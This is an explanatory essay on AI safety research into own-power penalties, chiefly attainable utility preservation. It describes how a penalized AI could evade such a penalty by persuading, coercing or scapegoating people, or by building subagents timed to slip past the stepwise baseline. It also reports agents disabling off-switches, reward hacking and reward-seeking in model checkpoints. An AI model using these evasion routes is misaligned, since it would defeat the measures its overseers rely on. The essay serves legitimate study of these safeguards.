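# When an AI penalized for its own power places capacity in people, institutions and tools

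## Background: what an own-power penalty measures

An own-power penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI's objective when the AI's ability to achieve goals changes or grows. It comes from research on side effects, in which researchers look for ways to let a machine follow an incomplete instruction without damaging things the instruction doesn't mention. The version with the most theory behind it is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency* (2019).

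The running example is a factory robot whose designers have written its task slightly wrong. If the robot goes to the wrong place, they can correct the instruction and try again, but that won't undo the damage if it breaks expensive equipment on the way. A robot that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals probably also keeps its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has managed to write that goal down. Alex Turner later applied the idea to power. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he asks whether people who cannot yet align a very intelligent agent with human interests could still build one that has limited impact and does not seek power on its own.

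### Attainable utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment. The state is the situation at a given moment, and a policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Designers express the task through a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The agent's score is its total reward over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

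A robot stands in a corridor, one move from a storeroom, and gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends inside. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot were already in the room and stayed there forever, it would collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. From the corridor, it collects 9 if it enters on the next step and 8.1 if it waits one step first. If a crate permanently blocks the door, it collects nothing.

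Those numbers are attainable utilities. The attainable utility of a goal is the reward an agent could expect to collect for it if the agent pursued that goal as well as possible from now on. The robot's actual job may be to carry a parcel to the front desk, and the 8.1 is the reward it could expect if it abandoned that job and went for the storeroom instead.

### The formula

AUP uses such hypothetical goals as a gauge. Alongside the task reward, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, reward functions that serve only to measure the agent's power. For each action, the agent then receives

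$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action being considered, ∅ is doing nothing, and R(s,a) is the ordinary task reward. Q_i(s,a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i after the agent takes action a, and Q_i(s,∅) is the same quantity after it does nothing. The numerator adds up how far the action shifts each attainable utility, in either direction. The denominator is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the scale the designer chose for the auxiliary rewards. λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task reward.

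Suppose the robot can deliver its parcel at once, for a reward of 1, by shoving the crate against the storeroom door. A detour takes one step longer and leaves the storeroom as reachable as before. Without a penalty, the robot takes the shortcut, which is worth 1, over the detour, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. If reaching the storeroom is the only auxiliary goal, the shortcut lowers the attainable utility for that goal from 8.1 to 0, so the fraction equals 1. At λ = 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the penalty reduces the shortcut's value to 0.33, and the robot takes the detour, which is still worth 0.9.

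The agent's behavior depends heavily on λ. In the original experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary attainable utility to zero, which made the penalty larger than the task reward. If λ is very low, the side effects return. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said he had become less hopeful about the method for very capable systems, partly because competing firms would each be tempted to allow a little more impact.

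The absolute value in the formula means that an agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Penalizing gains discourages the agent from resisting correction. If a robot hides from designers who are about to switch it off, it loses no ability and gains a great deal compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Turner and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent could reach its goal only by disabling its own off-switch, and the agent penalized only for losses disabled it. Penalizing gains also turns a method for protecting vases into a penalty on power.

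### Two readings of "doing nothing"

The comparison with inaction can be made in two ways. Under the inaction baseline, the agent compares the present with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, it takes the present as given and compares acting now with pausing now. The formula above uses the stepwise version.

In one experiment, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The inaction baseline compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized at every step while it is intact. With this baseline, the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, the rescued vase becomes part of the state against which later actions are compared, and the agent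 leaves it alone.

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, which the AXRP interview discusses using an example from Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors. An agent opens the front door to go out, and wind will now blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent is penalized for shutting the door and changing that outcome. Turner conceded that the baseline cannot distinguish wind from people responding to what the agent did, and he had no clean fix. Similarly, once an AI has set someone else to work on its behalf, their continued work is part of the default, and the penalty could have applied only to the step that set them to work.

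A single-step pause can also be too short to show how much power an action gains. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch now, its attainable utility for survival is 1/(1−γ). If it pauses once, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so its attainable utility is γ/(1−γ). The difference is exactly 1, whatever γ is. With the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250. They therefore have the agent compare acting and then idling for several steps with idling throughout. The version that looked only one step ahead disabled its off-switch, while the longer comparison, with the stepwise baseline and the absolute value, got the best outcome in all five test grids.

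### Why many goals, or survival

Power, in this framework, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which no single ordinary goal captures. The storeroom figure, for example, leaves out everything the robot might do elsewhere in the building. Designers therefore sample many auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, with no information about crates or off-switches. They used 30 by default, but five were enough to produce careful behavior. This suggests that most abilities rise and fall together, since an agent that gets stuck or switched off can do less of almost everything. If abilities to achieve different goals were largely unrelated, the designers would have needed an enormous sample before one reward happened to resemble "do not wedge the crate in the corner".

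In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found the same pattern in larger, randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. One random auxiliary reward was enough to produce it.

Survival is the other common gauge. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, and resources or control that help with most goals tend to help an agent stay on, so attainable utility for survival is a rough one-number proxy for power. But an agent might become far better at its actual task while its prospects of staying on hardly change. For very capable systems, Turner suggested on AXRP that designers might instead measure the agent's ability to pursue its main goal and penalize large increases in that ability, while still letting it make widgets.

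### When someone else holds the capacity

Every Q in the formula belongs to the same agent. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a 2026 paper on teaching neural networks to care for others, describes the futures AUP protects as "the agent's own options". Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Turner why the penalty measures the robot's options when a robot breaks a vase, since the loss seems to fall on the person who can no longer put the vase on the table. Turner's answer was largely practical. He said that nobody knows how to write down everything a human can do, and that if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, its abilities limit how much people can lose.

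That answer assumes that things get done mainly through the robot. What happens to the penalty if the AI instead leaves its own abilities roughly unchanged and builds up someone else's?

The word *holder* will stand for whoever or whatever has the capacity, and holders come in four kinds:

- A person: an office manager whom the AI has taught to run the payroll.
- An organization: a cleaning firm on a standing contract.
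- Infrastructure: a widened road to a warehouse.
- Software: a spreadsheet macro that reorders stock every night.

In the formula, they differ in the holder's response rule, meaning how the holder behaves as a function of what the AI does or asks. An agent computes its attainable utilities from a model of how its whole environment, including other people, reacts. In the same interview, Turner illustrates keeping one's options open with a shopper who can phone a friend to ask about a lift, or phone the friend and end the friendship. The friend owns the car, but the shopper's attainable utility for groceries still depends on which call the shopper makes.

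The penalty can count power that the AI gains through other people. If the office manager will make any payment the AI requests, the AI can achieve more than before, and its measured power can rise. If she runs the payroll in a way that suits the AI's task but would ignore its requests on anything else, the task gets done and the AI's measured power may hardly change. There is a proof that, under certain conditions, limiting the AI's own power also limits joint power, which is what the AI and a holder could achieve for a goal if both pursued it. A related concern is scapegoating, where an agent avoids a penalty by having others produce the penalized effects.

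The original experiments offer almost no evidence about an agent placing capacity in others. Their grids contain a pacing human and a moving pallet, and neither can do anything on the agent's behalf. Filan said that in such worlds "you can't build massive computers that do your bidding". Turner did not think AUP did much to prevent an AI from manipulating people, except where the manipulation would help the AI itself gain power.

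A robot that the AI builds for the purpose is a separate case. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) that in many circumstances an agent under an attainable-utility penalty can build a subagent, which can then grow very powerful and optimize the world, all without triggering the penalty. Because the AI writes the subagent's response rule, it can choose whatever behavior keeps the measurement from changing, including having the subagent restrain the AI itself. An office manager or a cleaning firm has habits, other obligations and a will that the AI did not design. Software is the hardest holder to distinguish from a subagent, since an AI can write a program as easily as it can use one. The stock macro counts as a holder because it does one ordinary job, but a program that the AI writes to pursue its entire objective is a subagent.

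### The planner in the proofs and the models in use

All these arguments concern an agent that works out the consequences of its actions and picks the action that maximizes the penalized objective. Most of the agents in *Conservative Agency* were planners of this type, with perfect models of their small environments. Such a planner will find any gap in the penalty that it can use to score higher on that objective.

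Language models are trained differently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a procedure that has the model generate responses, assigns them rewards, and updates the model to favor responses that earned more. Nothing in that procedure makes the reward function the model's goal. Turner has argued this since 2022, though his own earlier work on the penalty assumed otherwise. In his account, reward strengthens whatever internal computations led to it. A system rewarded for putting trash in a bin may become good at putting trash in bins and inclined to do it, without having the reward itself as a goal.

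He defended the view again in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Models often cheat, for instance by hardcoding the answers to a test, but Turner classes this as finding unintended solutions rather than pursuing reward for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged its model Claude step by step toward editing its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. In 2022 he had not taken into account that language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, and he now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did then. One reply to the post argues that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to aim to "solve the task", in a sense closer to the reward than to what the user meant.

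Newer evidence partly supports that reply. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the automated grader rewards, then tested whether the copies' behavior changed to match. They used checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model more sensitive to what it believed would score well. The test does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues treat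 reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with context.

Formal results about a planner that maximizes a penalized reward may not apply to a trained language model, whether those results are reassuring or worrying. Suppose a company added an own-power penalty to a model's training reward. The model might learn a habit, such as not asking for extra permissions in the kinds of task it trained on, and the habit might lapse in unfamiliar ones. A proof that the planner would stay within bounds would not rule out that lapse. A proof that the planner would route its power through an office manager would not show that the model would do the same. A model might also hand work to people and programs without any such penalty in its training, simply because that gets the job done.

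## The choice between restraining others and using them

Before he turned to attainable utility, Alex Turner designed a different side-effect penalty, called whitelisting. Designers list the changes to objects that they find acceptable, and the AI is penalized for any other change, even one that someone else causes. An AI penalized for broken vases therefore has a reason to keep people away from them. Turner called this clinginess. He worked out a solution in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), but found that it gave the AI a reason to use people instead of restraining them.

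### Five ways to be behind a forest fire

The post asks at what point someone can truly say that they didn't start a small forest fire in California. It offers five cases, each more remote than the one before:

- They light the fire, immediately and in plain view.
- They deliberately persuade someone else to light it.
- They incite someone else to light it without meaning to, though perhaps predictably.
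- They set off a moderately complex chain of events that convinces someone to light it.
- They cause a butterfly effect, a tiny disturbance that eventually leads to a fire.

Most people would say that responsibility decreases from one case to the next, but Turner wasn't sure. In every case there is a fire if the person acts and no fire if they don't. He guessed that the intuition comes from uncertainty, since people treat a result as beyond their control when they couldn't have foreseen it. Someone who knew every consequence in advance would not have that excuse. An AI that predicts well and is penalized for everything that follows from its choices therefore has a reason to take precautions against almost everything, including what other people might do.

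One could count only the effects the AI can predict. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that lifting a finger can disturb the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, and so change who is born. They argue that a measure of impact should count predictable effects. That excludes the butterfly effect but helps little with the rest of the list, because an AI that understands people may predict the result of persuading someone about as confidently as the result of striking a match.

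### Three ways to separate the AI's effects from a person's

Turner treated people as players who make choices, whereas whitelisting had treated them as objects like any other. His game has a human, H, who can stand for everyone else, and a machine, M. H follows a policy π_H and M follows a policy π_M, and effects(π_H, π_M) is the set of all side effects, immediate and delayed, that occur when they follow these policies. He then identifies the effects that belong to M in three increasingly difficult settings.

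In the simplest setting, each player chooses once. The post illustrates it with a control panel that has two buttons, one marked "Raze city for .001 utility" and the other "Don't". The AI compares the world in which it acts with the world in which it does nothing (∅), and pays for whatever occurs only in the former:

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H,\varnothing)$$

This works because the person has no chance to respond.

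In the next setting, both players choose repeatedly from options that never change. The person can now watch the AI and change her mind. Suppose the AI switches on a light, and she sees the light and decides to flood the basement. She wouldn't have done so if the AI had stayed idle, so the simple comparison puts the flood on the AI's account. Turner's remedy is to hold her reaction fixed. He writes π_H|π_M for what she would do after seeing the AI carry out its policy, and uses that behavior on both sides:

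$$\text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\ \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\ \varnothing)$$

She floods the basement in both worlds, the flood cancels, and the AI pays only for the light.

That remedy depends on her having the same options whatever the AI does. In the third setting, earlier actions change later options, as they do in real life. The AI pushes a vase to the left, which brings it within the person's reach, and she decides to break it. If we hold her reaction fixed but remove the push, she tries to break the vase but can't reach it, so it survives. The vase breaks only in the world where the AI acted, so the AI is penalized for a decision that she made freely. The simple comparison gives the same result, since she wouldn't have broken anything without the push.

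Turner's solution is to compare one step at a time. For each step of its plan, the AI simulates stopping after that step and stopping one step earlier, then looks for effects that occur only in the longer version. To exclude her decision while still detecting a vase that the AI has set rolling toward an edge, the simulated person has to behave as though she hasn't yet seen the newest step. When the newest step is the push, she doesn't react, and the AI is penalized for moving the vase. One step later, both simulations include the push, so she breaks the vase in both and the AI isn't penalized for the breakage.

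Another correction covers an AI that pushes a vase off a table and catches it. If a simulation stops this plan halfway, the vase breaks, though it never breaks in reality. The AI is therefore penalized only for effects that also occur, at the same time step, when it carries out the whole plan, and only once for each effect. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan and doesn't depend on how many people are involved.

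### What the AI gains under each rule

With the step-by-step comparison, the AI no longer has a reason to stop people from breaking vases, but it also isn't penalized for getting someone else to break one. Turner concluded that the AI can escape the penalty "by making H [the human] do its dirty work", which he soon called scapegoating. If the AI can reach the person only through what she sees and hears, it can threaten her with something bad enough that she carries out its plan. If it can also act on her body or brain, it can coerce her more directly. The scheme is safe only if the person is incorruptible or doesn't care which outcome she gets, since threats wouldn't sway her then.

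With the simple comparison, the AI is held responsible for everything people do in response to it, and it gains by putting them in what Turner calls stasis. The problem is worse without any comparison with inaction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a small grid that shows the effect. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. An agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt. Without a penalty, the agent performs well. With a penalty for departing from the starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt, because eating is irreversible. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes the problem, since the person eats the sushi in that world too. But the person never reacts to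 the agent, so the grid doesn't test Turner's harder case, in which people do things because of what the AI did.

He described impact penalties as lying on a continuum between these two ends, but a setting in the middle may not avoid both problems. Suppose an effect carries a penalty of 10, and the AI receives a share w of that penalty when a person produces the effect. Restraining the person adds 2 to the AI's penalty, and so does talking her into something.

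If she is about to produce the effect on her own initiative, restraining her incurs a penalty of 2 but spares the AI a penalty of 10w, so the AI has an incentive to restrain her whenever w is above 0.2. If the AI wants the effect, producing it directly incurs a penalty of 10, while persuading her to produce it incurs 2 + 10w, which is lower whenever w is below 0.8. At any share between 0.2 and 0.8, the AI has both incentives. In general, if the penalties are r for restraint, p for persuasion and c for the effect, a share that removes both incentives exists only when r + p is at least c. The designers therefore have to penalize restraint and persuasion heavily as well as split the blame, which requires a penalty that recognizes both acts.

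One reader of the post argued that the AI might already be penalized heavily for restraining people. Putting people in stasis is a large effect, so an AI held responsible for their reactions might prefer to influence them as little as possible, which sounds desirable. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the AI a strong incentive to undo things. He also doubted that the world in which the AI does nothing, which is used for comparison, looks the way people imagine it. If a newly installed AI sits idle, its owners will probably conclude that the design doesn't work and try another one, so the comparison world includes whatever the replacement does.

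He did not know how to handle persuasion. He asked how to distinguish, without value judgments, between an AI that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase and an AI that acts, after which someone decides to break a vase for some reason. A penalty for eliminating people seemed hard to implement robustly and would still allow other forms of coercion.

### What the argument takes for granted

The dilemma arises even under very generous assumptions. Turner supposes that the AI can identify every relevant agent, which he considers difficult to achieve robustly and sees no way around. He also supposes that it perfectly predicts other agents and the consequences of actions, and that there is a sensible way to reason about what each agent would have done otherwise. At first he also treats side effects as separate events that happen to identifiable objects, but he drops this assumption later in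 the post.

Relaxing the assumptions mostly makes things worse. If the AI fails to recognize some agent as an agent, that agent's effects become hard to distinguish from the AI's own. If prediction is imperfect, the AI isn't penalized for consequences it can't model, and the same reader pointed out that this rewards it for having its impact through those consequences. Perfect prediction does close one loophole. If an asteroid is going to hit the Earth anyway, the AI can't disguise its own destruction as the asteroid's unless it damages the same objects, in the same way, at the same time step.

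Turner ended the post more pessimistic than he began, though he had worked on the problem only briefly and thought he might have missed something. He guessed that any fix would either control what each agent knows at each step of the comparison or use something like the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants.

### The claim that attainable utility avoids the problem

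A few months later he decided that it was a mistake to count effects on the world at all. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post in which he introduced AUP, instead defines impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. It lists avoiding both clinginess and scapegoating among AUP's properties, and says briefly that AUP "clearly" gives no incentive for scapegoating.

Turner argued that AUP's penalty doesn't depend on culpability. If a burnt forest leaves the AI less able to achieve its auxiliary goals, its attainable utilities fall by the same amount whether it lit the fire or talked a camper into lighting it. The first four cases on Turner's list therefore incur the same penalty, as long as the AI foresees the fire. He applied the same reasoning to successors, meaning agents that the AI creates to carry on its work. Creating a powerful successor, he wrote, is basically as impactful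 as being one. The AI's own abilities grow if it can direct the successor and shrink if it can't, because the successor then competes with it for resources. AUP penalizes both changes.

To address clinginess, he relied on the stepwise baseline. Once people have started to react, their reactions are part of what happens by default, so the AI gains nothing by stopping them. It also can't reduce a penalty it has already incurred, because the total is a sum of absolute values and further actions can only leave it unchanged or increase it.

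The clinginess argument does not cover restraint just before the AI acts. The AI's simulation of acting and then waiting includes people's reactions, so an action that provokes a large reaction may incur a larger penalty than the same action taken after the AI has arranged for people not to react. The post lists this among the ways to game the penalty. Turner proposed an additional filter, intent verification, which imposes a penalty of 1.01 on any action that does not improve the AI's prospects on its task compared with doing nothing. The task can never be worth more than 1, so this penalty rules the action out. Preventing people's reactions in advance does nothing for the task, so he expected the filter to rule that out too. He left open how to apply the filter to broad actions such as "go to the store and buy food", which could combine useful work with a step that only reduces the penalty.

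The length of the simulated wait also matters. Krakovna and colleagues point out that Turner's team compared the two simulated futures at a single later moment and so missed anything that happens afterward. In their example, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks a few steps later. Their own version compares the futures at every later step, giving less weight to more distant ones. People can take weeks to respond to what an AI does, so a comparison that stops early may miss most of their response.

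### A person who is persuaded, not built

Stuart Armstrong's *Appendix* later gave a counterexample to the claim about successors, in which the AI builds an agent. Human beings pose a different difficulty because the AI doesn't have to build them, and they already hold jobs, money and authority. For Turner's equivalence to apply to them, persuading a minister would have to bring the AI about as large a penalty as holding the minister's office.

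Suppose the AI in the office manager example has a single auxiliary goal. The goal is worth 10 to the AI if the manager starts helping now and 5 if she never helps. With a γ of 0.996, it is worth 9.96 if she starts one step later. The AI persuades her to do whatever it asks.

The penalty depends on what would have happened if the AI had waited. If she is leaving the company today and this is the only chance to persuade her, doing nothing leaves the goal worth 5. The fraction in the AUP formula is then (10 − 5)/5 = 1, and at λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67, a serious deterrent when the task is worth 1. But if she sits at the same desk every day, the AI could persuade her on the next step just as easily, so doing nothing leaves the goal worth 9.96. The fraction drops to about 0.004 and the penalty to about 0.003.

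The longer comparison that solved this problem for the off-switch in *Conservative Agency* doesn't help here. An agent that idles long enough loses its chance to disable the switch, but it can still talk to someone who will be there tomorrow. The AI's measured power already includes everyone it could persuade, so a very persuasive AI starts with a high score and is penalized little for persuading people.

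There is some protection if she commits herself to the AI's task so firmly that she is no longer available for anything else. The value of the auxiliary goal then falls from 9.96 to 5, and the penalty is about 0.33. Suppose instead that the AI convinces her that the company should reorganize its payments in a way that happens to suit the AI's task, but she would ignore its requests on any other subject. Unless the new arrangement affects the auxiliary goal in some other way, the value of that goal is 5 both before and after the conversation. The penalty is then zero however much authority she brings to the task, which amounts to scapegoating even though the formula doesn't measure blame.

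Intent verification doesn't flag convincing her either, because the filter only flags actions that reduce the penalty without helping the task, and convincing her helps the task directly.

Turner's other safeguard penalizes the AI for any action that changes the chance of people switching it off. If the AI wins the loyalty of the person who controls the off switch, it is penalized for becoming more likely to stay on. It is also penalized if that person's colleagues would find out and object. But Turner noted that such an agent would still do small bad things when it was practically sure that nobody would find out, and a conversation that leaves someone sincerely convinced may leave little for colleagues to discover.

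Turner's alternative gauge, the AI's ability to pursue its own main goal, works better in the office manager's case. He also proposes it in his later review of *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The office manager's help with the payments raises that ability, so the gauge registers it even if she would refuse every other request. But it registers very little if the AI could have persuaded her at any time, and it can't distinguish manipulation from an honest request to a colleague, since both raise that ability equally if they bring the same help.

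## When a power penalty covers power held by another agent

Turner's claim that building a powerful successor is about as impactful as being one conflates what the AI could achieve for a goal, given how the other agent will actually respond to the AI, with what the two could achieve if both pursued that goal. An attainable-utility penalty measures only what the AI could achieve. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong worked out when a limit on the AI's power also limits the pair's. His example is a robot that can assemble a second robot, its helper, from nearby parts.

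### Excess power, alone and together

For a single auxiliary goal k, v_k(s, [π_A, π_B]) is the reward that k yields from state s if the AI, A, follows policy π_A and the helper, B, follows π_B. The helper has a response rule σ, so when the AI follows π_A, the helper follows σ(π_A). V_k(s′) is the attainable utility the AI would have had if it had never acted, and the AI cannot change this value.

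The AI's excess power is the most it could achieve for the goal, given the helper's response rule, minus the baseline:

$$P^{A}_k(s)=\max_{\pi_A} v_k\big(s,[\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)]\big)-V_k(s')$$

The excess power of the pair is their joint power minus the same baseline. Here both choose freely:

$$P^{A,B}_k(s)=\max_{\pi_A,\,\pi_B} v_k\big(s,[\pi_A,\pi_B]\big)-V_k(s')$$

The pair's excess power is always at least as large as the AI's, because the pair's formula includes every combination of policies in the AI's formula, plus those in which the helper departs from its rule. The gap can be large. Suppose the goal would be worth 5 to the AI if it had never acted, and is still worth 5 now. The helper has enough machinery to raise that to 50, but its program ignores the AI on this subject. The AI's excess power is then 0, and the pair's is 45.

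Designers compute the penalty by applying a function f to the excess power for each auxiliary goal and adding up the results. Whether the penalty covers the pair depends on whether f increases or decreases with excess power.

**Losing power.** If the AI pays only for falling below the baseline, f(x) = max(0, −x), which never rises as x grows. The pair's excess power is at least as large as the AI's, so the pair's shortfall is at most as large:

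$$f\big(P^{A,B}_k\big)\le f\big(P^{A}_k\big)$$

This holds for every auxiliary goal, and so for the total. If designers keep the AI's penalty for lost ability below some limit, the penalty for the AI and its helper together also stays below that limit, even if the designers don't know the helper exists. Krakovna's relative reachability, which penalizes only losses, has this property.

**Gaining power.** If the AI pays only for rising above the baseline, f(x) = max(0, x), and the inequality turns around. In the example the AI pays nothing, while a penalty on the pair would have been 45. One weaker limit survives. The AI's excess power is a maximum over all its policies, so the policy it really follows cannot do better than that maximum:

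$$v_k\big(s,[\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)]\big)-V_k(s')\le P^{A}_k(s)$$

Limiting the AI's penalty therefore limits what the AI and the helper actually achieve for the auxiliary goal, but not what they could achieve.

AUP uses the absolute value, which is the sum of these two functions. Under AUP, the pair can't become much weaker than the baseline or deliver much more of the auxiliary goal, but there is no limit on how strong it can become. Armstrong remarked that the reverse would have been better for low impact. The protection against losses is also weaker than it looks, because, as Naiff and Goel point out, a sufficiently powerful agent has so many actions to choose from that it can change the world drastically and still keep its ability to reach other states.

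Armstrong compares what is left to an older proposal called twenty billion questions, in which the AI must leave unchanged a very long list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Its designers meant the list to include things that any large expansion would disturb. Auxiliary rewards drawn at random aren't guaranteed to depend on such things, so a helper might grow very powerful without noticeably affecting any of these rewards.

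### The red and blue buttons

Armstrong's robot moves one square per turn. Its task gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. The only auxiliary reward gives 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The AI starts 8 turns from the red button, so its attainable utility for red is γ⁸, or 0.43 if γ is 0.9. If it had never acted, it would still be there, so the inaction baseline stays at γ⁸. Suppose at first that the penalty counts only gains in attainable utility. When the AI is d turns from the red button, its penalty is max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸) multiplied by the penalty's weight.

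Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one takes 9 turns but passes the red button. One square away from the red button, the AI's attainable utility for red would be 0.9, and the penalty for that turn alone would be 0.47. The long one takes 28 turns and keeps the AI at least 8 squares from red until it passes through a one-way door next to the blue button. The AI can't go back through the door, so being near the red button no longer gives it any power over that button. If the penalty has a high weight, the AI takes the long corridor and collects γ²⁸, which is about 0.05.

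Now suppose the AI can build a helper and send it down the short corridor. When the helper passes the red button, it is one move from pressing it. But the penalty depends on what the AI could achieve, and the AI can't have the helper press the button because the helper takes no instructions. The AI would still have to walk 8 turns, so its attainable utility stays at 0.43 and it incurs no penalty. If the helper takes 5 turns to build, the blue reward arrives on turn 14 and is worth 0.23, more than four times the reward from the detour. Building the helper is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

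Without the one-way door, building the helper looks even better. The blue button is less than 8 squares from the red one, so an AI that walks there by either route is penalized on the way in, while one that stays at home and sends the helper is not.

The surviving inequality still restricts the helper's route, however. Suppose the red button lies in the short corridor, so that any robot going that way must step on it. Once the helper sets off, the AI only has to wait for red to be pressed. The AI's attainable utility climbs from γ⁷ to 1 as the helper approaches, and the AI is penalized throughout. The helper therefore has to take the long corridor, though it can go much closer to the red button than the AI could.

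A small change to the auxiliary reward shows how weak that inequality is. Suppose red gives a reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The helper can now use the short corridor without triggering anything by pausing on the button for one extra turn. The AI could not do the same without being penalized, because its power is measured as if it would pursue red as well as possible, and an AI pursuing red would not wait for the extra turn.

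### Why the AI has to give up control

The escape fails if the helper obeys orders. If the AI can shout "go south!" as the helper passes the red button, and the helper will do it, then the AI's best policy for red is to shout. Its attainable utility for red rises to 0.9, and it incurs the same 0.47 penalty as if it were standing there itself. To avoid that penalty, the helper would have to take the long corridor too.

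The order of construction matters for the same reason. Armstrong's AI assembles the helper without legs, programs it, and only then attaches the legs. The AI should also fix the program early and make it hard to change, because if it can still reprogram a nearly finished helper to pursue the red button, it has power over that button. The program tells the helper to do nothing until it sees that the AI is not pursuing the red button. After that, the helper may do anything except press the button. The AI's power is measured as if it were pursuing the red button. In that case the helper never moves, so building it does not change the AI's measured power.

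When the penalty is on losses, the AI needs the opposite kind of helper, an obedient one. In another version of the grid, the AI starts 15 turns from the red button and has to give its legs to the helper. The AI can then no longer walk to the red button, so its attainable utility drops from γ¹⁵ to 0. An independent helper can't repair this. If the helper doesn't reach the red button within 15 turns, the AI's attainable utility is still below its starting level, and if it does, it uses up a reward that is available only once. With an obedient helper, the AI keeps its attainable utility because it could order the helper to the red button at any time, and it orders the helper to the blue button instead.

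If the penalty uses the absolute value of the change in power, the AI needs a helper that obeys it just enough to keep its measured power at the baseline. Suppose the AI was 8 turns from the red button and has given away its only means of moving. The helper stays within 8 squares of the button and would go there if told to, but would take exactly 8 turns. The AI's measured power is then γ⁸, the same as the baseline. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps very little cash but holds on to a bank card.

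When there are many auxiliary goals, he suggests that the helper could disable the AI, with the AI's cooperation, until the AI can only stay silent or ask for more of some goal k. If the AI asks, the helper supplies just enough to match the baseline. While the AI stays silent, which it does forever, the helper can do what it wants as long as it keeps every auxiliary goal at or below the baseline. In the most extreme version, the AI is in a box inside the helper, which has promised to obey the AI in circumstances that will never arise.

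It is unclear how likely this is outside a grid. Armstrong acknowledges that the helper has to satisfy many constraints when there are many auxiliary goals, and that it must compensate the AI for the resources used to build it. But he found solutions by hand, and a capable AI would have far more actions to choose from. The helper also only needs to bring the penalty below what the AI would incur by doing its task another way, not to zero.

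One reader suggested that the penalty might discourage an AI from building a powerful helper. If an AI can build helpers, its attainable utility for each auxiliary goal may depend mainly on which helpers it could still build. If a specialist in one goal is easier to build than a powerful generalist, committing to the generalist might lower the AI's attainable utility for every goal and bring a heavy penalty. Armstrong's evidence, a proof and hand-worked grids, doesn't settle how often a trained system would find such a helper worth building.

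The obvious remedy is to penalize the pair's power directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalizes AUP so that designers can replace attainable utilities with any scoring function, which could include a score for the pair's power. But someone still has to specify what the helper is and what it could have done. Armstrong's helper might be a mindless machine that only rolls forward, or even a boulder. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if a boulder decided to turn south, and the same is true of a machine whose program rules out turning south, as the boulder's momentum does.

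### When the AI stands still

These results use the inaction baseline. Under AUP's usual stepwise baseline, an AI gets no penalty for doing nothing, whatever anyone else is doing. So if the AI does nothing once the helper is running, it can be penalized only for the steps that led up to the helper's activation.

Armstrong's AI avoids a penalty during those steps by programming the helper to do nothing for its first two turns and anything at all afterward. While the AI is building the helper, its fastest way to the red button is to walk there itself. Even if the button is right beside the unfinished helper, the AI would need one turn to finish the helper and the helper would need another to step onto the button, and the AI can walk there in two. Its attainable utility for red therefore never changes, and it incurs no penalty. One reader described the method as building a helper that is slightly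 worse than the AI at each auxiliary goal, then releasing it.

In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong shows that the one-step baseline fails for every measure that compares two states, including the one called "twenty billion questions".

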